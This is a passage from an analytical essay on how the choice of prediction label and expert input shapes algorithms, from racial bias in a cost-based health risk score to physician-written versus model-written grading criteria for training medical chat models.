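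The two results fit together because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that transport, work and child care make it harder for poorer patients to get care, and that distrust and discrimination also contribute. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

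Among patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. To show how large the health gap was, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. The simulation used information on how ill patients turned out to be, which is not available in advance, and it never replaced a white patient with a sicker white one, so the figure does not estimate the effect of a corrected algorithm.

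### The same data with other outcomes

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models, each on a different label. They built all three in the same way, without race as an input, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and how many of those patients were Black.

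| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, with no change to the learning method. The top group then accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, but its share of avoidable spending barely fell, from 18.7% to 18.2%. Care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about saving money therefore had little reason to prefer total cost as the label, and would have done better to predict avoidable cost.

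The primary care doctors could in principle have corrected the scores, since they saw each patient's records before deciding. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, which is not significantly different. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% for the random picks and 6.4% for a rule that took the patients with the worst predicted health in each band. Eligibility rules limited the doctors' choices, and they may have had good reasons that the records don't show. Still, their review of individual cases did far less to correct the bias than a different label would have.

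Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which they don't name. The manufacturer repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the test measured health. The manufacturer could therefore remove most of the gap without a new algorithm, though nobody had yet tested whether the change made patients healthier.

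### How closer fitting can make the error worse

Suppose a hospital has one free place in its programme and two candidates. Ann has four chronic conditions and lives next to a clinic. Ben has five and lives two hours away. Patients near the clinic cost $1,000 a year per condition, and distant patients cost $700 because they miss appointments. Nearby and distant patients are equally common at every level of illness.

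A crude model given only the number of conditions will learn the average cost, $850 per condition, while a better model that is also given each patient's address will predict cost perfectly.

| | Conditions | Actual cost | Crude model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | $4,000 | $3,400 | $4,000 |
| Ben | 5 | $3,500 | $4,250 | $3,500 |

The crude model's cost predictions are off by $600 for Ann and $750 for Ben, but it ranks Ben first, which is right because he is sicker. The more accurate model predicts both costs exactly but ranks Ann first, so she gets the place. It differs from the crude model only in that it accounts for people who live far away getting less care. A developer who tests both models on cost will choose the one that leads to the worse decision, and collecting more cost data will only confirm that choice.

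Obermeyer's data offer weak evidence of the same effect. Black patients made up 17.7% of the top group under the commercial algorithm, which was trained on national data, and 14.1% under the cost model fitted to the hospital's own patients. The comparison is loose because the second figure comes from a third of the data.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when an extra input does harm. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model, and Z a possible new input. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives more accurate predictions of Y whenever

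$$\operatorname{sign}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)\big] = -\operatorname{sign}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)\big]$$

Leaving Z out helps if, among people who are alike on X, a higher Z goes with more of the proxy but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. It also helps if Z has no relation to the true outcome once X is known. Ben's address is an example of the second case, since it predicts lower spending but adds no information about his health beyond X.

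Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise their score when it should lower it.

They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of Obermeyer's data, which the original team had released to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted cost, one using all 150 inputs and the other using 128, without past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had. Extra inputs don't cause this problem when errors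 in the label are purely random, and in that case they generally help.

Michie saw little harm in experts naming too many measures, since a learning program could discard the useless ones. That depends on having the right label. Here the label is cost, so the program keeps a measure that predicts cost but is misleading about need. Developers can calculate from their data how an input relates to cost, but if nobody has recorded true need, they have to use knowledge of the subject to judge how the input relates to need. As with Dawes's sums, the expert's most valuable contribution may be deciding whether an input should raise or lower the score.

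### Whose expertise was missing

Specialists had accepted the cost label. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, had evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools. The actuaries were experts in a related problem, predicting cost so that insurers can set premiums. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes that a forecast of spending can help with pricing and still be a poor way to decide who would benefit from more care.

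Knowing how the data came about helped reveal the problem. Before an insurer records any cost, a patient has to notice a symptom, get time off work, reach a clinic and persuade a doctor that something is wrong. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. The four people who exposed the problem worked in medicine, public health, health policy and economics, and they knew to compare spending with illness.

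A learning algorithm could not have worked this out from the claims data alone. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that different causes can produce identical data, so modellers also need experiments and expert knowledge. People without professional training have some of that knowledge. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) argues that those who frame a problem may lack the experience to understand its causes, and recommends working with the groups most at risk. Patients who had missed appointments because there was no bus could have explained part of the gap, though probably not its size.

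*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* divides the responsibility among data scientists who may not have seen how unequal access would affect the scores, compliance staff who may not have known how to audit them, and clinicians who may have accepted a low score without question. This seems fair, but a clinician sees one patient at a time and would have had trouble spotting a pattern that took data from nearly 50,000 patients to establish.

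Recht objected that contests between experts and formulas begin only after someone has posed the problem. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how one company posed a problem. One of the two researchers worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce business, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews there. It follows a project at a subsidiary that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted loans. The subsidiary hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads.

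A company's business team decided that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the data scientists had almost nothing to learn from. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 made a loan much more likely, so the team redefined a good lead as someone with a score above 500. Many people were in ranges such as 476–525, which include scores on both sides of 500, and the models could barely distinguish those above it from those below. The company eventually halted the project.

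The last substitution was possible because the business analysts knew car finance and its 500 threshold. Their expertise here helped the team move further from its original goal, because the team kept asking what the available data could support. Matching borrowers to dealers would have given most of them some chance of a loan. The cut-off would have excluded everyone below 500, though it might also have led dealers to consider people they had previously turned away. Passi and Barocas report that the team never explicitly debated these effects. The two researchers chose this project because the process was especially visible in it, but they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company.

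For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people in 2020 who were building AI for uses such as health care, farming and conservation. Of these, 23 worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers found that 92% of them had experienced at least one chain of problems that started with the data, and 43.4% had experienced one that the researchers attributed to inadequate knowledge of the subject.

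In one Indian project, a model predicted where poachers would strike next. Patrollers disputed its predictions, and the developers then learned that most past attacks were missing from their data. Following the model could have concentrated patrols in the wrong places and driven poaching elsewhere. Testing on held-out data would not have revealed the problem if the same attacks were missing from the test data.

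These percentages come from developers' own accounts. The study has no comparison group of projects that closely involved experts, so it can't show how many failures experts would have prevented. Developers who did work with experts mostly used them to collect data or find out what had gone wrong. Sambasivan and colleagues recommend involving experts throughout, from defining the outcome to checking the results. They also recall a joke, attributed to the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek, that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. Speech recognition has a good label, though, because people can listen to a recording and write down what the speaker said, while the poaching data had no such check until the patrollers saw the predictions.

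### Every measure of health is a proxy

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for medical need. A condition appears in a patient's records only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement and access to care as well as disease. If Black patients are less likely to be diagnosed, Obermeyer's count understates their illness, and the real gap is larger than the reported one. The count also gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure.

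Medical specialists have made similar mistakes with outcomes that sound much closer to health than cost does. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes the Framingham Risk Score, which predicts coronary heart disease. Doctors used it to judge the risk of heart disease more generally, but it left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. A later calculator added strokes but still omitted heart failure, and the American Heart Association has since released one that includes it. For diabetes, Coots and colleagues combined patients' reports of a diagnosis with a blood test, because diagnoses alone would miss people who rarely see a doctor.

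*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) accepts that some measurement bias is inevitable but says it is especially harmful when it works against a vulnerable group. This seems a reasonable answer to the objection, since imperfect proxies are not all equally bad. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test. That is probably true if the test only measured how well cost tracks health overall. But cost failed another simple statistical test, which compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

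The choice of what to predict depends partly on the hospital's aims, which may differ from another hospital's, so better measurement alone can't settle it. A hospital that wants to prevent emergencies should predict something different from one that wants to help the sickest patients, even if those patients would benefit less. A physician can explain how each label relates to each aim but has no special authority to choose the aim. In the Denver bullet dispute, policymakers named the aims and ballistics experts rated the bullets. A hospital might divide the work similarly.

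Even with an agreed aim, small technical choices can affect who is selected. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites research on tax audits in which a model could predict either how much tax a person had misreported or whether the amount exceeded a threshold. The two versions selected very different groups for audit. Coots and colleagues propose judging such choices by their consequences, including how they help or harm the people affected. For care management, that would mean estimating how much each patient gains from the programme, a difficult task that developers avoided when they chose to predict need.

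Checking a label for bias now takes less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the three outcomes that Obermeyer and colleagues compared. The method could identify the least biased outcome using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. But it can only compare outcomes that someone has already proposed, so a person who knows the subject still has to think of alternatives such as avoidable cost or active chronic conditions. Hospitals also have no standard procedure to follow. In a review of 109 articles on reducing racial and ethnic bias in clinical algorithms, Cary found many strategies but no agreement on a single best practice for meeting the US health department's requirements.

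## Medical models trained on physicians' answers and criteria

Developers of a medical chat model usually have to rely on physicians' opinions of its answers, whereas a hospital can eventually check a risk score against its patients' health. Physicians can write answers for the model to learn from or list criteria that a good answer should meet. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model in both ways and in several others. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells AI developers training data, including data written by experts.

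### Six ways to train one model

The questions came from OpenAI's HealthBench, to which 262 physicians contributed over 11 months (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026, *Health-SCORE*). The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, and 4,203 of the 5,000 conversations also have an ideal answer approved by clinicians. Gunjal and colleagues tested on 1,000 prompts and trained on about 3,500 of the others.

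The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small by current standards at 7 billion parameters. One method trained it to copy expert answers. The other five used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o-mini giving each answer a single mark from 1 to 10. These five differed in what the grader was given besides the question and the answer. The last column of the table shows how much of the physicians' marking scheme the trained model satisfied on the test prompts.

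| Training method | What the experts supplied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark | nothing | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, given a reference answer | answers | 31.7% |
| Mark guided by criteria that a model wrote from the question alone | nothing | 32.0% |
| Mark guided by criteria that physicians wrote | criteria | 34.8% |
| Mark guided by criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | answers | 35.9% |

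Giving the grader a reference answer added 7.8 points compared with an unaided overall mark, and giving it model-written criteria added 8.1. Criteria written from a reference answer added 12.0, less than the 15.9 points of the two separate gains combined, so a reference answer and a list of criteria probably help the grader in some of the same ways.

Another of the paper's medical questions shows what a reference answer can contribute. A 65 kg man has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. GPT-4o turned this into a criterion requiring a recommendation of about 150. A model that wrote criteria from the question alone could easily have made 780 the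 right answer.

### Physicians' criteria against a model's

The last two rows of the table compare criteria written by physicians with criteria written by a model that had seen a reference answer. The physicians' criteria scored 1.1 points lower, despite the advantage that the test itself consists of criteria written by the same group of physicians in the same style.

That gap is too small to mean much. The paper gives no error bars, and what appears to be the same recipe, in which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the criteria from reference answers, scores 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another. Repeating such runs is feasible with small models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used a similar split of HealthBench and averaged five runs of each method, on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

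The result is best read as a tie. The model wrote the criteria in the physicians' place, but it worked from answers that experts had written or approved, so the tie doesn't show that the physicians were unnecessary. When o3-mini wrote criteria without a reference answer, they led to a score of 32.4%.

Reference answers may help less when a better model writes the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write criteria from the questions alone, which led to scores from 31.1% to 34.2%. GPT-4o's criteria produced the highest of these scores, close to the 34.8% from physicians' criteria. The researchers didn't give GPT-4o reference answers in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much the answers would have raised the score.

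Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial for writing good criteria. Part of their evidence is a test in which grader models chose between a clinician-approved answer and a deliberately worsened copy. The graders did better with criteria based on reference answers than with criteria written without them. But the reference was probably the approved answer itself, in which case criteria based on it were bound to favour it.

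"Expert" is also a loose term here, since Scale AI's own summary of the research applies "expert guidance" to reference answers written by "a human expert or a stronger LLM". This matters more for the paper's larger collection of 20,166 medical questions, which includes the bicarbonate example, than for the HealthBench comparison, where clinicians had approved the ideal answers. The larger collection's reference answers came from existing datasets, and a physician may never have seen some of them. Scale AI sells experts' work, so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing their value, though the tie between physicians and o3-mini doesn't serve that interest.

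### Why copying did worst

The model scored 20.4% when it was trained to copy expert answers, 31.7% when the grader compared its answers with the same sort of expert answer, and 35.9% when another model turned such answers into criteria. The score depended far more on how the training used physicians' knowledge than on whether a physician or a model wrote the criteria.

Training a model to copy a physician's answer teaches it to reproduce one particular wording. The training treats a sentence telling a patient to go to hospital much the same as one wishing him well, so it doesn't show the model which of them made the answer good. In reinforcement learning, the model learns which of its own answers are better, and grading them against a list of criteria allows for good answers that look nothing like the physician's.

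In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), mainly at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, had similar trouble training a model to copy answers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the physicians' criteria and ideal answers for 3,000 HealthBench questions and had it write three answers to each. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to copy these answers. Its score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions fluctuated without lasting improvement. The model had apparently learned only how to answer the training questions. A much larger collection of answers might work better, but neither study tested one.

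### Importance labels

In the Scale AI experiments, the model that wrote the criteria also labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues removed these features one at a time.

| Criteria used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without labels | 38.8% |
| No pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

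Removing the labels raised the score by 1.6 points, which is probably noise. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it by 2.3 points. This loosely fits Dawes's finding that equal weights work well once someone has chosen the right measures. The fit is loose because the labels came from a language model, so the experiment didn't test weights set by physicians, and because a grader that gives one overall mark can still give some criteria more weight than others without labels.

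In their main experiments, the researchers also tried adding up the criteria by formula, with weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. This generally worked less well than having the grader read the criteria and give an overall mark. Meehl's followers would have expected the formula to do better. One possible reason it didn't is that the grader can check the finished answer for mistakes that no criterion mentions, whereas the clinicians in Meehl's studies mostly had to predict later outcomes.

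The researchers suggest that the pitfalls made no difference because anticipating a model's worst mistakes takes human intuition and expertise. The wording of the pitfalls may also have been at fault. According to the paper, pitfalls are phrased positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns credit for meeting them. But under the published instructions, the model had to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The pitfall for the bicarbonate question is "Does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidity too fast. With a weight of +0.9, a grader that applied this literally would reward an answer for leaving the risks out. Dawes's sums depend on getting the direction of each measure right, and a physician who read the list would probably have caught the reversal.

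### Physicians as editors

Physicians can also correct criteria drafted by a model, which takes less time than writing them from scratch. Lyu and colleagues collected 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers used the majority choice. GPT-5.1 drafted lists of criteria to match these choices. One physician corrected each list and another checked the corrections, and they repeated this until they agreed. About three-quarters of the lists needed only one round.

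The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the drafts and on the corrected lists. Its HealthBench score was 40.6 before training, 46.9 after training on the drafts and 51.0 after training on the corrected lists. The physicians' corrections therefore added 4.1 points to the 6.3 gained from GPT-5.1's drafts. This probably understates the physicians' contribution, because GPT-5.1 had been given their preferred answer when it wrote the drafts.

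On another medical test, the reasoning score rose from 39.2 to 46.1 with the corrected lists but didn't rise with the drafts. The safety and ethics score was higher with the drafts, at 85.3 compared with 81.7 for the corrected lists.

The work was cheap, costing $15,173, or $2.16 per question. The 111 physicians worked a total of 632 hours at $24 an hour. That is less than five and a half minutes per question, which had to cover at least one physician's corrections and another's check. Physicians who spent longer might have found more to correct.

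Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from physicians' criteria over o3-mini's, while Lyu and colleagues found a clear benefit from physicians' corrections. The results are compatible because o3-mini had a reference answer to work from and GPT-5.1 didn't. In both studies, a model wrote better criteria when it had more of the physicians' knowledge, either from an answer or from corrections.

### Criteria that physicians write once

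Even at $2.16 per question, physicians can't correct criteria for every question a developer might want to use. Lyu and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in the corrected lists and, with physicians' help, condensed them into 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. One principle, for example, is to use calm language and give ordered next steps when an emergency can't be ruled out. GPT-5.1 then used the relevant principles to write criteria for each question. On the original 7,034 questions, these criteria worked as well as the corrected lists, with a score of 51.1 against 51.0. Adding 16,872 new questions, whose criteria no physician checked, raised the score to 52.9.

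Yang and colleagues at the health-care company Optum similarly condensed HealthBench's own criteria for tasks that involve health data, such as writing clinical notes, into 29 criteria. Another model picks the ones that apply to each question, and all of them count equally. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 34.5%, compared with 32.1% when GPT-4.1 wrote new criteria for every question. This difference is weak evidence because the set contains only 477 conversations for training and testing together.

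Picking the relevant criteria for each question mattered much more. When Yang and colleagues applied all 29 to every question, the score fell from 34.5% to 5.1%. One criterion, that "the answer should provide a combination therapy", helps explain the drop. Combination therapy is sensible for some infections, but a model that earned points for it on every question would recommend two drugs to people who need none.

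For *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from Ant Group, experts wrote the general criteria directly. Practising physicians wrote 50 for medicine, on subjects such as dosage, recognising emergencies and admitting uncertainty. Doctoral students wrote 103 for mathematics. For each question, a language model selects and weights the relevant criteria, and several other models adapt them to the question. For the man with the tight chest, the general criterion about recognising emergencies might become "tells the patient to call an ambulance now". Two further models then look for overlaps and vague wording and edit the result.

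Experts review samples of the output and can change the criteria between training runs. In one illustrative case, the task was to prove that a whole number is even if its square is even. The criteria required several correct examples, so an answer that checked 2, 4 and 6 got full marks. The expert gave it zero and had the criteria rewritten to require a proof.

To test whether the experts' framework helped, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same questions with different criteria. The medical test used 500 HealthBench prompts, and one of the mathematical tests used AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school competition.

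| Reward | HealthBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.43 | 23.33 |
| Correct final answer only | not applicable | 37.75 |
| Five generic criteria | 47.84 | 39.31 |
| Criteria for each question, without the framework | 47.27 | 32.98 |
| Criteria from the framework, before editing | 48.18 | 36.67 |
| Criteria from the framework, after editing | 50.54 | 41.63 |

The researchers emphasise the comparison between the framework's edited criteria and criteria made without the framework. The gain was 3.27 points in medicine and 8.65 on AIME 2024. But before editing, the framework's criteria were only 0.91 points ahead in medicine, and editing by language models added the other 2.36. The criteria made without the framework came with the training questions, and nobody put them through the same editing, so the experts' share of the gain could be anywhere from small to nearly all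 of it.

The framework's 8.65-point advantage on AIME amounts to fewer than three problems out of only 30. On two larger mathematical tests, its advantage was between 1.1 and 1.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

In the mathematical column, checking only the final answer worked better than using detailed criteria written without the framework or the framework's criteria before editing. Detailed criteria can therefore do harm when a reliable automatic check exists. But checking only the final answer can reward incomplete reasoning, as another of Wang's examples shows. A model had to find the whole number closest to a long sum. It estimated the sum at 7.875 and correctly answered 8, but never showed that its estimate was accurate enough to rule out 7 or 9. A check of the final answer would have given full marks, while the criteria gave none.

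### A reward from 100 graded examples

Experts can supply even less. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at Vanguard, an American investment company, built a reward from about 100 graded examples. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite users' questions as search queries, so that a passage containing the answer would appear in the first few results.

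The obvious reward is 1 if such a passage appears and 0 if it doesn't. The trouble lies in how the learning algorithm, which most of the medical studies also used, compares a group of attempts at the same question. It adjusts the model according to each attempt's advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. If all the attempts get the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing. For a question on which the model succeeds one time in ten, the chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 43%. In practice the problem was much worse, and only 6.5% of the groups had any difference in reward.

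The experts graded each example and explained their grade under four headings: whether the query kept the user's meaning, named the important people or things, was specific, and was cleanly written. The headings became criteria with weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. A grader model scored every new query on these criteria, and the researchers combined this score with a finer measure of the search results.

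| Method | Answer in the first three results |
|---|---|
| User's question, not rewritten | 71.91% |
| Trained on success or failure | 67.96% |
| Trained on the finer search measure | 71.94% |
| The same, with 15% weight on the experts' criteria | 74.00% |
| With 30% weight | 73.62% |
| With 45% weight | 73.92% |

The finer measure produced differences in 41.4% of the groups, but the resulting queries were no better than the user's own question. Adding the experts' criteria raised the score by about two points. With 9,000 test questions, the sampling error of each score is about half a point, so the gain is probably not due to the choice of questions, though a second training run might have given a different result. Changing the weight of the criteria made almost no difference, as Dawes might have predicted.

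This is promising evidence that a small amount of grading can help a lot, but it doesn't show that experts have to do the grading. The questions were about general knowledge, not finance, and most careful people would agree that a search query should keep the user's meaning. Bansal and colleagues didn't compare the experts' criteria with criteria that a language model wrote by itself.

### Larger models and other tests

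Gunjal's model was modest even by 2025 standards, and physicians' criteria might matter more or less for a stronger one. The models tested so far are well below the best current ones. Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model, and their 29 criteria again did better than the ones GPT-4.1 wrote for each question. Lyu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on criteria based on their physicians' principles, which raised its HealthBench score from 46.8 to 59.5, about level with OpenAI's much larger o3. They didn't train that model on GPT-5.1's unaided drafts, so it's unclear how much the physicians added.

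Models are also getting better at writing criteria. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reported that synthetic training data still helped but brought smaller gains because of its quality. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, have a model write several lists of criteria, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, and then add and remove criteria. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on these lists did 4.5% better on HealthBench than with the best rival automatic method. The lists' scores also agreed 9% more closely with those from expert-written lists. Because these comparisons are with other automatic methods, they don't show whether physicians' own criteria would have trained a better model.

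A higher HealthBench score doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more medicine. Wang's full method, which also has the model copy good answers on criteria it keeps failing, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 44.90 to 60.32, but its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, only went from 63.94 to 64.02. A newer 9-billion-parameter model did gain 7.2 points on MedQA. After Lyu's small model was trained on GPT-5.1's medical drafts, its score on a creative-writing test rose from 13.2 to 50.5. Much of what these models learn from medical criteria is probably how to follow instructions, organise an answer or score well with a grader model, and teaching that doesn't require a physician.

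## Marking criteria written by people and by models

In the medical experiments, criteria that a language model wrote from a reference answer trained a model about as well as criteria that physicians wrote. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), however, human-written criteria worked better. Grader models correctly picked the better of two answers 73–85% of the time when they used criteria written by people, but only 47–60% of the time when they used criteria they had written themselves.

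### The same grader with different criteria

RubricBench contains 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. Just over a third of the requests are general chat, about a quarter are coding questions, about a quarter are science questions, and the rest test instruction following and safety. For each request, two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for a good answer, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. They worked from the request alone, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they liked. Most lists have four to six items.

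Zhang and colleagues tested each grader with no criteria, with criteria it had written from the request, and with the annotators' criteria, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how often each grader chose the answer that people preferred.

| Grader | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria | Gain from human over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
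| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |

DeepSeek-v3.2 improved a lot when it wrote its own criteria, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro gained only about three points. More computation didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and letting Gemini 3 Flash revise its list made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% when given just two criteria drawn at random from the annotators' list.

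The problem was mostly the criteria, not how the graders applied them. Two people who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92% of the time with the annotators' criteria but only 61% of the time with Gemini's.

The researchers also compared the human list item by item with lists that models wrote using five published methods. The models recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and the best method starts from headings that people chose. Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", which seems harsh. Two criteria counted as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so a sensible criterion that the annotators hadn't thought of would count as a hallucination too.

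### An impossible request

One user asked for a Java program that would convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with its own query language, and handle "all the cases". The annotators considered this unrealistic. Their criteria required an answer to say so, state which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The model's criteria required a particular software library that the user hadn't mentioned, a particular programming pattern, and support for "all the cases".

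One answer offered a partial converter but claimed it handled everything. The other explained that the full task wasn't feasible and proposed a limited version. People preferred the second answer, but the first did better under the model's criteria.

The honest answer may not have been much use, though. In a separate analysis of grading errors, Zhang and colleagues describe two answers to the same request. One has code that doesn't compile, and the other compiles but has only comments where the conversion should be. If these are the same two answers, neither gave the user a working converter.

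Another user asked what 120,000 in savings would grow to over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The annotators wanted the response to ask for the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%. The missing rate matters a great deal, because 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 689,000 at 6%. Some users would still prefer a worked example to a question.

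In both cases the annotators noticed a problem with the request, while the model wrote criteria for carrying it out. The knowledge involved isn't rare. A language model would probably say no if asked directly whether a short program can convert every SQL query, but the model's criteria didn't include this point.

### What the gap measures

The gap of 22 to 28 points applies to pairs of answers that the researchers chose for being hard to judge. They took the pairs from existing collections and kept those with a demanding request, a worse answer that looked better (for example, because it was more neatly formatted or at least 1.5 times as long), or faulty reasoning that a correct conclusion might hide. This selection is probably why DeepSeek-v3.2 without criteria was right only 38.8% of the time, compared with the 50% it would get by guessing. Grader models are known to favour long and polished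 answers, so the gap on an ordinary mix of answers is probably much smaller.

Some of the gap between human-written and model-written criteria is disagreement rather than error, because people supplied both the preferences and the human-written criteria. An annotator who thinks a good answer should make clear what is unknown will write that criterion, and people who share this view will have preferred the answer that does so. A model's criteria count as wrong if they reflect a different but defensible view, such as that a worked example at 3% is more helpful than a question.

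Some criteria reflect a policy on what an AI model should refuse. One request asked for a detailed description of a real pop star's headless body. The annotators' criteria required a refusal, while the model's called for vivid detail. Graders can't work out from subject knowledge which of these requests a company wants refused. On the safety pairs, human criteria raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 25.3% to 91.3%, while on instruction following the rise was only from 74.2% to 85.5%. But safety makes up only 7% of the pairs, and leaving it out would reduce Gemini 3 Flash's overall gap from about 27 points to about 24.

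RubricBench's nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, with experience in evaluating language models. They were well qualified to judge a request for Java code, but the benchmark can't show how much a cardiologist or a tax lawyer would add in their own subjects.

### How good the criteria look

An expert who reads criteria written by a model may find little wrong with them. In *ADARUBRIC*, Ding (2026) had a language model write criteria for judging AI agents that browse the web, call other software or work on code. Five experts rated criteria for 60 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5.

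| Source of criteria | Relevance | Lack of overlap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic (helpfulness, safety, fluency) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Template written by hand for each field | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Language model | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Experts | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The model's criteria did nearly as well as the experts' and better than the handmade templates. They occasionally omitted special cases, such as how an agent should handle CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to block automated visitors) or limits on how often it may call a service.

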